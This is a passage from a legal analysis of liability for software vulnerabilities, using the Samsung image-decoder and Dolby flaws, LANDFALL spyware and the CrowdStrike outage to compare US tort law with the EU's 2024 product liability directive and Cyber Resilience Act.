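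The DNG flaw was simple enough that an outsider reading the source code might have found it before July 2024. But the attackers could have read the same code, and nobody can say who would have found the flaw first, so a plaintiff would be asking the jury to guess whether publishing the code would have prevented the harm.

The clearest case for disclosure is the wait for the Dolby patch. Suppose Google had had the source code, learned of the flaw on the same day as Dolby, and taken the same 89 days to ship a repair. Pixel owners would have received it on 23 September 2025 instead of 5 January 2026. Someone attacked during those 104 days could plausibly blame the secrecy. But Dolby could have prevented the same attack by promptly sending Google a repaired binary, so a claim over the delay would be simpler than one over the secrecy.

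It is hard to call withholding source code a design defect. The evidence that open code is safer is too weak to make publication a reasonable alternative design, and a well-tested closed decoder may be safer than a neglected open one.

Secrecy is more useful to a plaintiff as an aggravating fact in a negligence claim. A supplier that keeps its code closed, doesn't test it and takes months to repair it has left its customers dependent on testing and prompt repairs that it didn't provide. A closed-source supplier that tested thoroughly, shared the results and sent out repairs quickly would have a good answer to that argument.

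For most victims, though, secrecy mainly makes their case harder to prove. Judges can reduce this difficulty by ordering vendors to produce the relevant source code and test records early, under restrictions that protect trade secrets, and by giving experts enough time to read them. The European Union's new rules include disclosure orders for this purpose. If a vendor refuses to produce its records, a judge has good reason to let the jury assume they would have helped the plaintiff.

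## Attackers, recoverable losses and contract terms

A victim can prove that a vendor built its parser carelessly and still lose. The vendor can blame the criminal who wrote the malicious file, argue that the victim lost only money, or point to a licence in which the victim gave up the right to sue.

### Whether the attacker breaks the chain

Every attack on a parser has at least two causes, the vulnerability and the attacker who exploits it. A court first asks whether the harm would have happened without the vendor's mistake, which is usually easy to answer once an expert has found the flaw. It is harder to decide whether the attacker's crime is a "superseding cause", an event that shifts legal responsibility from the vendor to somebody else.

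A crime is most likely to excuse a careless defendant when it has little to do with the risk that made the defendant careless. Suppose a phone's battery drains too fast because of a careless design, and a thief robs the owner while she is looking for somewhere to charge it. The maker should have expected the design to annoy customers, but not to lead to a robbery. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second), however, a criminal act doesn't excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant negligent. For example, a burglary doesn't excuse a locksmith who fitted a lock that any key can open.

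A parser for messages from strangers is like the lock, because the main reason to check a length field is that the sender may have lied about it. A vendor that omits the check therefore takes exactly the risk that the attacker exploits. Quramsoft's possible defence that Qmage was meant only for trusted files would also help it here, because hostile files would then have been a less obvious danger.

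Courts are still cautious about making one person pay for another's crime. Musser notes that such duties are rare and usually depend on a special relationship. His main example is *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), in which a landlord knew of repeated assaults in the shared parts of a building but stopped employing a doorman. An attacker then assaulted a tenant, and a federal appeals court held the landlord liable. Only the landlord could protect those areas, much as only a vendor can repair a closed binary. But the court made the duty depend on what the landlord knew about earlier crimes.

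Louisiana's highest court used a sliding scale in *Posecai v. Wal-Mart* (1999). A business needs to post security guards only if crime is highly foreseeable, but less foreseeable crime may still require cheaper measures. For a parser, this would support requiring fuzzing before anyone has attacked the product, but a costly rewrite only after more serious warnings. In litigation over a hacker's theft of Capital One customers' data, a federal court also treated whether the hacker's crime was a superseding cause largely as a question of foreseeability.

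Musser thinks these cases are a poor fit for software liability proposals. A landlord who carelessly injures a tenant is already liable, so *Kline* only extended an existing duty. A software developer usually isn't liable for financial losses that its own bugs cause, so it would be odd to make it pay when a hacker causes the same losses. He also notes that the legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky documented courts' resistance to "enabling torts", meaning liability for making someone else's wrong possible. Zipursky later co-wrote the article proposing product liability for vulnerable software.

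Musser is right about financial losses, but the landlord comparison understates vendors' responsibility. The landlord in *Kline* failed to protect tenants from an outside danger, whereas a vendor that ships a parser without a bounds check is more like the careless locksmith, because it created the opening that attackers use.

The attacker's skill matters more to whether the vendor was careless than to whether the attack breaks the chain of causation. Phone makers aren't expected to stop every state-backed spy. But if a basic test would have found the flaw used to install LANDFALL, the skill of the attackers who found it first does not excuse the vendor for missing it.

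An attack may also need flaws in several companies' products. In an attack like Project Zero's on the Pixel 9, the flaws in Dolby's decoder and in the driver would each be a cause of the harm, so neither company could avoid liability just by blaming the other.

The victim may also recover less from the vendor if the jury assigns part of the fault to the attacker. Georgia's highest court held in *Couch v. Red Roof Inns* (2012) that jurors may assign a share of fault to a criminal. Florida's highest court refused to reduce a careless business's liability this way in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997). If a Georgia jury put 80% of the blame on an unidentified hacker, a victim with a $100,000 loss might collect only $20,000 from the vendor.

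### When the victim had not installed a patch

A vendor that has released a patch will argue that the victim should have installed it, but that argument rarely defeats the claim by itself. Most states apply comparative fault, which reduces the award by the victim's share of the blame. A shop that suffers $100,000 of recoverable damage and bears 30% of the blame for ignoring a patch would receive $70,000. If its share were 60%, it would receive $40,000 in California but nothing in Texas, which bars claims by claimants who are mostly at fault.

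The jury should first ask whether the patch would have stopped the attack, then consider what the victim knew, how long the patch had been available and how hard it was to install. An owner who postponed Samsung's April 2025 update could not have known that it fixed the DNG flaw, because Samsung didn't announce that until September. But she did know that security updates usually matter, so a delay of several months is harder to excuse than one of a few days. Someone attacked before any patch reached her phone is not at fault.

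Refusing a patch can be sensible. Musser describes an Intel patch for a processor vulnerability that reportedly slowed some devices by as much as 50%. Customers sued over the lost performance, and the court dismissed their negligence claims because they had suffered only economic loss. Musser asks whether someone who refused the patch and was then hacked should recover nothing. The answer should depend on what else that person could have done. A company that kept an exposed server running at full speed for a year took an obvious risk, but one that isolated the server while it looked for a better repair may have acted reasonably.

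The CrowdStrike outage is another reason not to assume that a careful customer installs every update immediately. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. According to Delta Air Lines' complaint (2024), CrowdStrike pushed a faulty update even to customers who hadn't turned on automatic updates. A bank that spends two days testing a patch on a few machines before installing it everywhere is trying to avoid that kind of accident.

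### Musser's objection to liability only for vulnerabilities

Many legislative proposals would make vendors liable only when an attacker exploits a vulnerability. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body created by Congress, proposed liability for harm from "a cyber incident caused or enabled by a covered security vulnerability". Musser thinks limiting liability to attacks is arbitrary, and he compares two disasters to support this view.

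In 2017 hackers backed by Russia slipped malicious code into accounting software made by Linkos Group, a Ukrainian company. The attack, called NotPetya, spread around the world and cost about $10 billion. CrowdStrike's update did about as much damage without any attacker. Linkos almost certainly couldn't have kept out such capable hackers, while CrowdStrike seems to have cut corners. Yet nearly all the current proposals would expose Linkos to liability but not CrowdStrike.

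It is also hard to say which bugs count as vulnerabilities. Some become exploitable only in certain configurations, or after someone invents a new technique. Musser gives the example of a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign because someone has stuck tape on it. The car makes a mistake its developers didn't expect, but whoever put the tape there hasn't broken through any security barrier.

It is also not clear that an attack should be necessary for a claim. In 2021 researchers found a severe vulnerability in Log4j, an open-source library that records what a program does. One US federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it, and would have spent about as much time if no attacker had ever tried to get in. But this loss resembles the cost of repairing a product, which buyers normally bear themselves.

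Musser adds that such a law could push vendors to release hasty patches that harm users more than the vulnerability would have. The Solarium proposal would protect a vendor that released a patch within 90 days of learning about the flaw, and would not make the vendor liable for a bug in the patch.

The comparison with CrowdStrike is persuasive. The part about Linkos is weaker, because a victim who had to prove carelessness would probably lose against Linkos anyway. Musser also concedes in a footnote that theft of secrets, unlike crashes and deleted files, results mostly from vulnerabilities, because someone has to receive the secrets. A law aimed at surveillance could therefore reasonably focus on vulnerabilities, although he knows of no advocate who has defended the distinction for that reason. Existing negligence law doesn't need the distinction, because liability depends on whether the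 defendant was careless and what harm followed.

### The economic loss rule

The economic loss rule usually prevents people from recovering purely financial losses in negligence or product liability claims. Musser gives two reasons for it, which apply to different relationships.

Between strangers, the rule keeps a brief mistake from creating unlimited liability. If a software failure closes an airport, then airlines, passengers, taxi drivers, hotels and people waiting for the passengers in other cities may all lose money. If they could all sue, one bug might bankrupt almost any company.

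The rule leaves companies that have a contract with each other to decide in advance who will bear such losses. The US Supreme Court gave this reason for the rule in *East River S.S. Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case about defective turbines on supertankers. The companies that had chartered the ships sued for repair costs and lost income. The turbines had damaged only themselves, so the Court held that the loss was a matter for contract law. A buyer who wants more protection can negotiate a warranty or buy insurance.

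The second reason is much less convincing when applied to someone buying a phone. She can't negotiate with Samsung over image decoders and has probably never heard of them. Even a large company often has to accept a software vendor's standard terms.

States also disagree about how far the rule goes. Florida's highest court confined it to product liability in 2013, which leaves more room for an ordinary negligence claim. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), New Jersey's highest court let an airline sue for lost business after a railway accident forced it to evacuate its terminal. The court allowed recovery when the defendant should have known that an identifiable group was likely to suffer the loss. Musser cites the case for the strict rule, which the court described but rejected.

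Whether the economic loss rule bars a claim can depend on where the customer lives. In 2014, in litigation over hackers' theft of customers' data from the retailer Target, a federal judge in Minnesota considered the law of eleven states and found that the rule did not bar the customers' claims outright in six of them. The ruling came early in the case, and Target held the stolen data but was not the vendor of a faulty program.

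### How four kinds of loss fare

**Physical injury** is the easiest loss to recover for, because the economic loss rule doesn't apply to it. Musser cites *Graves v. CAS Medical Systems* (2012), in which parents alleged that their child died because a software error had silenced a baby monitor's alarm. South Carolina's highest court accepted that such a claim was possible in principle, but the parents lost because their experts' evidence was inadequate. A flaw in a photo decoder will seldom injure anyone directly, but one in a hospital device might. A dissident attacked at home after her phone was hacked could also claim for physical injury, but she would have to prove that the attackers used the phone to find her.

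**Lost data** is harder to classify. Musser treats accidental deletion as purely economic harm, but a victim could reply that the photographs on her phone are her own property, separate from the defective product. *Saratoga Fishing v. Martinac* (1997), a later maritime case, offers some support. After a defective boat sank, the Supreme Court allowed recovery for the skiff and fishing net that its first owner had added, treating them as "other property". Photographs are rather like the net, since the owner added them after buying the phone, but a court may not accept that intangible files are property for this purpose.

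If the flaw only makes the phone unusable, the product has damaged itself, and *East River* points towards contract law. Suing the decoder's supplier instead may not help, because the court in the Intel case refused to treat a computer as separate from the chips inside it.

**Surveillance** invades the victim's privacy and may cause her serious distress, harms that are neither physical nor purely financial. Courts restrict negligence claims for distress without physical harm. She could sue the spies, if she could find them, for deliberately intruding on her private life, but that claim requires intent, so it wouldn't work against a vendor that was only careless. If she paid for a new phone or a security consultant, the economic loss rule may prevent her from recovering the money. American courts therefore might not readily compensate the people LANDFALL's operators spied on, even if they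 suffered badly.

Business interruption is the standard example of economic loss. A company whose computers stop working for five days may lose millions even if no machinery breaks. If the company bought the software, the vendor will rely on the contract; otherwise, it will argue that it owed the company no duty of care. *People Express* offers a way around that second argument, but few jurisdictions follow it.

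### Limiting claims to people close to the contract

Musser's plan to treat developers as professionals would relax the economic loss rule, but only for a developer's customers and a few others the developer expected to rely on the work. This is a near-privity limit, since "privity" means a direct contractual relationship.

Clients of other professionals can already recover financial losses caused by careless work. A client can't tell whether an accountant has been careful, and the accountant can promise careful work but not a perfect result. Musser says the same is true of software, especially since vendors usually withhold the source code. The secrecy of a closed binary thus helps justify a duty to the customer, even if the secrecy isn't itself a defect.

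Under the Restatement's rules on economic harm, someone other than the client can sue a professional only if:

- the professional had a financial interest in the work;
- the claimant belonged to a limited group whom the work was meant to benefit;
- the claimant lost money by relying on the work in a transaction that the professional intended to influence.

Musser gives the example of law graduates who sued a developer over faulty software that a state agency used to report bar exam results. The developer of such software at least knows who will depend on it.

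Musser worries about ruinous claims partly because of insurance: every copy of a program has the same bug, so an insurer can't rely on most customers escaping harm. He applies the Solarium proposal, which would cap damages at 15% of a vendor's annual revenue, to SolarWinds. At the time of the 2020 SolarWinds hack, 425 of the 500 largest US companies used its product. The cap seems to apply to each lawsuit, so claims by those companies alone could reach 425 × 15%, or nearly 64 times SolarWinds' annual revenue.

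The limit would also protect volunteers who give code away, because they have no customers. It would leave out people whose data a customer holds. Musser replies that the customer's lawsuit would still deter careless vendors, because the customer loses more than any one of those people, with an average data breach costing a business $4.88 million.

That reply works for a hacked shop but not for the owner of a hacked phone. When spyware enters through Quramsoft's decoder, the owner suffers most of the harm and Samsung may lose very little, so Samsung has no strong reason to sue its supplier. Musser's arguments are also mainly about financial loss, so they would not justify reviving the contract requirement that American courts have largely abandoned for physical injuries since *MacPherson v. Buick*.

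Near-privity would not fully solve the problem of ruinous claims either, as Musser admits. CrowdStrike had a contract with each company that bought Falcon, and together those customers could still have claimed far more than it could pay.

### Disclaimers and liability caps

Software licences commonly disclaim any promise of quality, exclude liability in tort, and cap what the vendor will pay at a fixed amount. Musser reports that courts routinely enforce these terms, even when the customer had no chance to negotiate. He quotes Michael Scott's 2008 finding that no reported decision had clearly held a software vendor in breach of an express warranty.

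Vendors sometimes give warranties. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report filed in March 2026, says that the company typically warrants that its cloud services will meet general industry standards. Customers of one premium service also get a limited warranty covering some costs of a security breach. CrowdStrike insures itself against warranty claims and reports no material costs from them. A warranty may be easier to enforce than a tort duty, but the contract usually limits the payment as well.

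A disclaimer is much weaker against a claim for physical injury. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third), a seller can't use a disclaimer to defeat an otherwise valid product liability claim for harm to a person from a new product. The Uniform Commercial Code presumes that excluding damages for personal injury caused by consumer goods is unconscionable, but makes no such presumption about commercial losses.

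Contract terms also normally bind only the people who agreed to them. Samsung's contract with Quramsoft can determine which company ultimately bears a loss, but it can't take away a phone owner's claim. The owner may have accepted Samsung's terms when she set up the phone, and a court would have to decide what those cover. A passer-by injured by somebody else's hacked device hasn't accepted any terms for that device.

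### *Delta v. CrowdStrike*

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a file of new detection rules for Falcon. More than 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, and many could not restart. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at more than $500 million.

CrowdStrike explained the crash in a technical analysis the following month. The rules had 21 input fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had caused no trouble before because earlier rules accepted anything in the last field. A new rule then required Falcon to check the 21st value, so Falcon read past the end of the list into memory it shouldn't have been reading. CrowdStrike's tool for checking new files had approved the file because it was also designed as if 21 values would be supplied. Falcon's driver ran in the core of Windows, where such an error can crash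 the whole computer.

This is close to the mistake in Heartbleed, except that CrowdStrike itself supplied the faulty file. If an attacker could have supplied one, the missing check would have been a vulnerability, which supports Musser's point that the two kinds of bug are often technically alike.

Delta's complaint, filed in October 2024, included claims for breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass, fraud and product liability. CrowdStrike replied that the companies' June 2022 contract capped its liability and excluded indirect and consequential losses. It also argued, as NBC Philadelphia reported, that Georgia's economic loss rule prevented Delta from turning a contract dispute into a tort claim.

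These defences probably explain Delta's choice of claims. Georgia courts generally enforce a clause that limits liability for ordinary negligence, but not one that excuses gross negligence, which in Georgia means failing to take even slight care. The economic loss rule doesn't usually bar a claim against someone who caused the loss deliberately, for instance by fraud.

Press accounts of the 16 May 2025 ruling in Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike differed sharply. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) said that Delta could pursue "much of" its lawsuit. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* said that Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe had thrown out the most serious claims, including product liability and deceptive business practices. But Delta had withdrawn those two claims before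 she ruled, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, which quotes the order.

The order allowed the gross negligence claim to continue. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike released the update without minimal testing and without first trying it on a small group of customers. Ellerbe relied on Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error, and noted that CrowdStrike's president publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong".

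She also allowed the claim for computer trespass. Delta said it had chosen not to receive automatic updates, so CrowdStrike had no permission to install this one. Ellerbe held that Delta had "sufficiently alleged" that CrowdStrike knew its access was unauthorised.

Ellerbe rejected the part of Delta's fraud claim that concerned statements made before 30 June 2022, when the companies made their agreement. Reuters reported that Delta could still argue that CrowdStrike had falsely promised not to put an unauthorised "back door" into Delta's computers.

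The ruling was less favourable to Delta on damages. Ellerbe wrote that Delta's general arguments for recovering more than the contract allowed, including those about the economic loss rule, were not "persuasive". CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap any award in the single-digit millions of dollars. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost.

The ruling does not establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, because Ellerbe had to assume that Delta's allegations were true. A Georgia judge can dismiss a claim at this stage only if certain that no provable facts would let the plaintiff win. The case also won't decide whether Falcon is a product or whether its design was defective, because Delta dropped its product liability claim.

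Other plaintiffs can still use the emphasis on basic testing. A customer bound by a liability cap could liken the missing one-computer test to a failure to test Qmage, which crashed when Jurczyk merely changed the picture's stated size. Expert reviewers needed weeks of preparation to find the Dolby flaw, so it would be poor evidence of gross negligence.

CrowdStrike's later promises could help Delta show what was feasible. SecurityWeek reported that the company planned to test these updates more, including by fuzzing, and to release them in stages. CrowdStrike had already claimed on its website that it always tried new services on a small group before releasing them to everyone, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2026) in a lawsuit by investors. The court dismissed that lawsuit in January 2026, but the case concerned securities law rather than the quality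 of the update.

Delta's own conduct may reduce any award. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say that Delta recovered slowly because its computer systems were outdated and it refused their help. If a court agrees, Delta may not be awarded damages for the later days of disruption. The US government also investigated Delta's response and closed the investigation in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

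The lawsuit had not reached trial when CrowdStrike filed its quarterly report for the period ending 30 April 2026. The two companies were still exchanging evidence, and CrowdStrike said it could not estimate its possible losses. It had offered some other customers settlements that were too small to affect its accounts and that its insurance would cover. Its expenses from the outage since July 2024, after insurance, had reached about $196 million, including legal and professional fees. A vendor can therefore face large expenses after a major failure even when its contracts cap its liability.

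### The passengers' claims

Airline passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so no contractual liability cap limited their claims. In August 2024 some of them sued the company in Texas for negligence and public nuisance, seeking compensation for replacement flights, hotels, lost wages and other costs.

Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case in June 2025 without deciding whether CrowdStrike had been careless. The federal Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services, and he held that it barred the passengers' claims even though they had sued a software vendor rather than an airline. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* quotes his reasoning that liability would encourage cybersecurity vendors to change their services for airlines specifically, which would affect the airlines much as regulation would.

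The Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026 in an unpublished decision that consists of the word "affirmed" and a reference to the court's rules. In June the passengers asked all of the court's judges to reconsider. *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (Chiem, 2026) reports that they were also claiming for stress and physical injuries suffered while stranded.

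The decision offers little guidance on software outside aviation. If CrowdStrike's update delayed a patient's operation, she would not have to overcome the Airline Deregulation Act. If her condition worsened, she would have a physical injury and could avoid the economic loss rule, but she would still have to prove that CrowdStrike owed her a duty and that the delay caused the injury. If she lost only a week's wages, the rule would probably defeat her claim in most states.

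## How the European Union's new rules decide the same case

European Union countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring a new product liability law into force. The law removes most of the obstacles an American phone owner would face, including the arguments about the attacker and the licence. The biggest remaining obstacle is that spying on someone doesn't by itself count as damage.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law. Each member state must write a directive's rules into its own law, so victims sue under a national statute. The directive's articles are binding, and the non-binding recitals before them explain the articles and guide judges.

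Suppose a company first supplies a phone to the EU market in January 2027, and a woman in Germany buys it. In 2028 a picture message exploits a flaw in the phone's closed decoder and installs spyware, which records her calls, copies her messages and deletes her family photographs. She later needs treatment for an anxiety disorder.

### Software as a product

Liability under the new rules doesn't depend on fault. Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of a product, whereas American courts still disagree about whether software is one. Under recital 13, software counts as a product whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, so a website that converts photographs on its own servers would probably be supplying a product too.

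Recital 13 excludes information, such as the content of e-books and media files and "the mere source code of software". A compiled decoder is clearly not excluded, because it runs on the phone and causes the damage by running. The exclusion also differs from Kamp's proposal, because a company that sells a working program remains liable for it even if it also publishes the source code.

The directive doesn't define "mere source code", so some supplier will probably argue that it provided only information because it delivered source code and the phone maker compiled it. A court would probably reject this argument, since a component can be intangible under Article 4(4) and the supplier would otherwise escape liability just by changing how it delivers the same decoder.

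### The safety that people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the particular owner expected. It resembles the American consumer-expectation test, but the judge doesn't first have to decide whether ordinary users have enough everyday experience of the product. The vendor's argument that everybody knows software has bugs is also weaker here, because people can be entitled to more safety than they have learned to expect.

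Article 7(2) lists circumstances that a court must consider, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of other products that people are likely to use with it. Receiving a picture is among the most foreseeable uses of a phone, and people are likely to use the phone with a messaging app that opens pictures automatically. A warning would not protect the vendor, because under recital 31 it can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

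However, Recital 32 allows but doesn't require a court to find a product defective because of a vulnerability, so not every vulnerability is a defect. A phone maker could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a phone to withstand professional spyware developers. That argument would be weak for a decoder as fragile as Qmage but stronger for the Dolby flaw. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects courts will have to work out when a software error justifies compensation.

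The vendor might also argue that a flaw that exposes secrets is a privacy problem, not a safety problem. The directive's standard is about protecting health and property, so this argument has some force for a Heartbleed-type flaw, which only lets an attacker read memory. It is much weaker when the attacker can take over the phone, since someone who can copy files can usually delete them too.

Under Article 7(3), a court can't find a product defective solely because a better one exists or because the maker later improved it. Neither the bounds check in Apple's version of the Dolby decoder nor a patch would therefore be enough on its own to prove a defect. The owner could still use both as part of a larger case, and she doesn't have to propose a reasonable alternative design.

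Under Recital 30, once a claimant has proved that one product is defective, a court may treat others from the same production series as defective without examining each one. Every copy of a decoder is identical, so the first successful claim could make later ones much easier. But the recital's example is life-sustaining medical devices, and a court might not extend the rule to phones.

### Who has to pay

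The owner can sue both the phone maker and the company that wrote the decoder. Under Article 8(1), the phone maker is liable for a defective component it built into the phone. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the phone defective. Article 12 makes the two companies jointly and severally liable, so she can collect the whole sum from either and leave them to settle their shares.

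If a manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, she can sue the company that handled storage and shipping. A shop is liable only if nobody can identify one of these companies in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

Quramsoft could invoke Article 11(1)(f), under which a component's maker isn't liable if it proves that the defect resulted from the finished product's design or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. Quramsoft would have to prove that Samsung created the danger by exposing the Qmage decoder to strangers' files, and a judge might still find the decoder defective no matter where Samsung used it.

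Under Article 12(2), a small software company can protect itself by contract against claims from a phone maker that uses its software. If the phone maker agreed to waive its right to recover the money, it can't make the software company reimburse it for compensating a victim. The victim can still sue the software company directly. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reported in August 2026 that the German and Slovak bills left this rule out, and that the German government thought ordinary contract law already covered it.

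If the decoder came in a photo app that the owner downloaded herself, the app's maker would be liable. The phone maker would not be liable merely because the phone allowed her to install the app, but it might share the liability if it had presented the app as part of the phone. Recital 50 gives the example of a television advertised as including a video app that the buyer must download from somebody else's website.

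### Open-source code

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If volunteers write a library like OpenSSL and a phone maker builds it into a product, recital 15 makes the phone maker, not the volunteers, liable for the library's flaws. Choi considers this arrangement impractical.

The open-source exclusion depends on how the software is supplied, as well as on its price. Under recital 14, software is commercial if the supplier charges for it or takes users' personal data for purposes other than improving its security or compatibility. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) thinks a free tool on a company's website probably would not qualify for the exclusion. The exclusion may therefore be hard to apply in some cases where large companies publish code as part of their business. Dolby and Quramsoft could not use it because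 their decoders are closed source.

### Which losses count

Article 6 limits compensation to these kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for professional purposes.

Suppose the phone's owner spends €2,000 on treatment, €600 on restoring her photographs, €700 on a new phone and €1,500 on a security consultant. She should be able to recover the first two amounts, or €2,600 of her €4,800. She can't recover the price of the phone because it is the defective product. Suing only the decoder's maker wouldn't change this, because Article 6 also excludes a product damaged by its own component. The consultant's fee is probably pure economic loss, which under recital 24 doesn't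 by itself give rise to a claim. She couldn't recover the €600 either if she had a backup that let her restore the photographs at no cost.

She could also seek compensation for pain and suffering, to the extent German law allows. Her anxiety disorder qualifies as an injury if a doctor certifies it and it affects her general health. Without a diagnosis, she would recover nothing for knowing that a stranger had listened to her calls. Recital 24 groups privacy infringements with pure economic loss, and recital 20 distinguishes leaked data from destroyed data. A LANDFALL-type attacker who secretly copies all of a healthy victim's data without deleting any could therefore leave the victim without a claim.

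She may still have a claim under data protection law, which the directive leaves unaffected. But that law mainly regulates organisations that handle personal data, and the phone maker may never have handled hers. This gap is a serious weakness in the new rules as a response to spyware.

Only natural persons can claim under Article 5, though an insurer can take over the claim of a person it has compensated. A company whose server was hijacked through a decoder therefore gets nothing, however large its loss. Recital 22 also excludes data that an individual uses for work, even if she uses them privately as well. A freelance journalist who uses one phone for everything could claim for her family photographs but not for her recorded interviews.

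### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them under Article 10(1). For a claimant who has only a closed binary, the rules that make this easier matter more.

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. A technician's report of spyware on her phone, together with published research on the decoder, might be enough. The judge must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who reads the source code. The judge can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which would help a claimant facing thousands of pages of code. The company can request evidence in return, so the claimant may have to hand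 over data from her phone.

The duty to hand over documents is familiar to American lawyers but a considerable change for some European courts. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update from the law firm Reed Smith, notes that Belgium's government has acknowledged the duty goes beyond its existing rules. National laws will also differ. According to Inside Privacy, Denmark's bill lets courts order a company to compile existing information into new documents, while Finland's doesn't and also rules out fines for companies that refuse.

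A refusal would still be costly, because Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. The court must also presume one in these situations:

- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- Despite disclosure, she faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, for instance because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect is likely.

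Recital 46's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A picture that makes a phone erase itself would be similar. Spyware is a poor fit because the phone appears to work normally, so the owner would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. Recital 48 requires her to argue that the difficulty exists but not to prove it.

This presumption is much more generous to claimants than the American ruling in *Coates*, the airbag case. But a vendor can argue that once it has handed over the source code, an expert can find the flaw without excessive difficulty. Disclosure therefore helps the claimant find proof, but it also helps the vendor defeat the presumption. Courts will have to decide how much expert work is excessive for a claim worth €2,600.

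Article 10 provides similar help with causation. If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If spyware has erased the picture that carried it, the owner may only be able to show that the spyware probably entered through the decoder. That can be enough where proving causation would be excessively difficult. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the owner had installed the spyware herself from a fake app.

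### How the Cyber Resilience Act fits in

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU regulation on the security of "products with digital elements", including phones, baby monitors and apps. It applies directly, without national laws to implement it. It matters to an injured person because a court assessing a defect must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, and a product that fails to meet a mandatory one may be presumed defective.

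The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Under the deadlines reported in the Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. For other severe security incidents, it is due within a month.

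These duties would probably have made little difference to the Dolby case, because they apply to vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting. They might have applied to the flaw that LANDFALL used, but only once Samsung learned of the attacks, and that date isn't public. A late report seems unlikely to trigger the presumption of a defect by itself, since reporting a flaw to the authorities doesn't make the decoder any safer. The reports are mainly useful to a claimant as a dated record of what the manufacturer knew.

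The Act's rules on how companies build and maintain products are more useful. As adopted in 2024, they require manufacturers to limit the ways attackers can reach a product, check components from other companies, and ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A phone that automatically sends strangers' files to an obscure, untested decoder would be hard to reconcile with those duties. The duties apply only from 11 December 2027, about a year after the liability rules.

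The owner's phone reached the market during that year. She could still argue that the public was entitled to expect such basic precautions in 2027, especially since the EU had already adopted them. But to get the presumption, she would need to find another mandatory rule that the phone broke. EUbusiness' *Brussels issues guidance to support businesses' implementation of EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported in July that the EU had published guidance on meeting the Act's obligations, so manufacturers can't easily claim to be surprised by them.

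### Attackers, updates and the remaining defences

Under Article 13(1), a vendor cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party helped to cause the damage, and recital 55 gives the example of a hacker exploiting a vulnerability. The vendor in the earlier Georgia example would therefore owe the victim's full loss, provided the rules cover every part of it.

The owner's own carelessness can still reduce her award or defeat her claim. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A court would presumably weigh much the same facts as an American jury.

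A vendor can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the cause was software, an update or the lack of a necessary security update, and that cause was within the manufacturer's control. Suppose a phone was safe when sold, but an update two years later let messages from strangers reach its old video decoder. A European owner could hold the manufacturer liable for a defective phone. That would be harder in an American strict liability claim.

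The rule about missing updates matters less for a flaw like the one LANDFALL used, which was already in the decoder at the time of sale. The owner could base her claim on that original defect without arguing about how quickly Samsung should have patched it. The rule is more useful when new methods of attack make an old design unsafe. According to Recital 51, the directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that is able to provide them and doesn't may be liable for the resulting harm. It is unclear how long courts will expect a manufacturer to keep providing updates after it has announced the end of support.

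The owner has three years to sue once she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. Her right to sue generally expires ten years after the phone reached the market, and routine patches don't restart the ten-year period.

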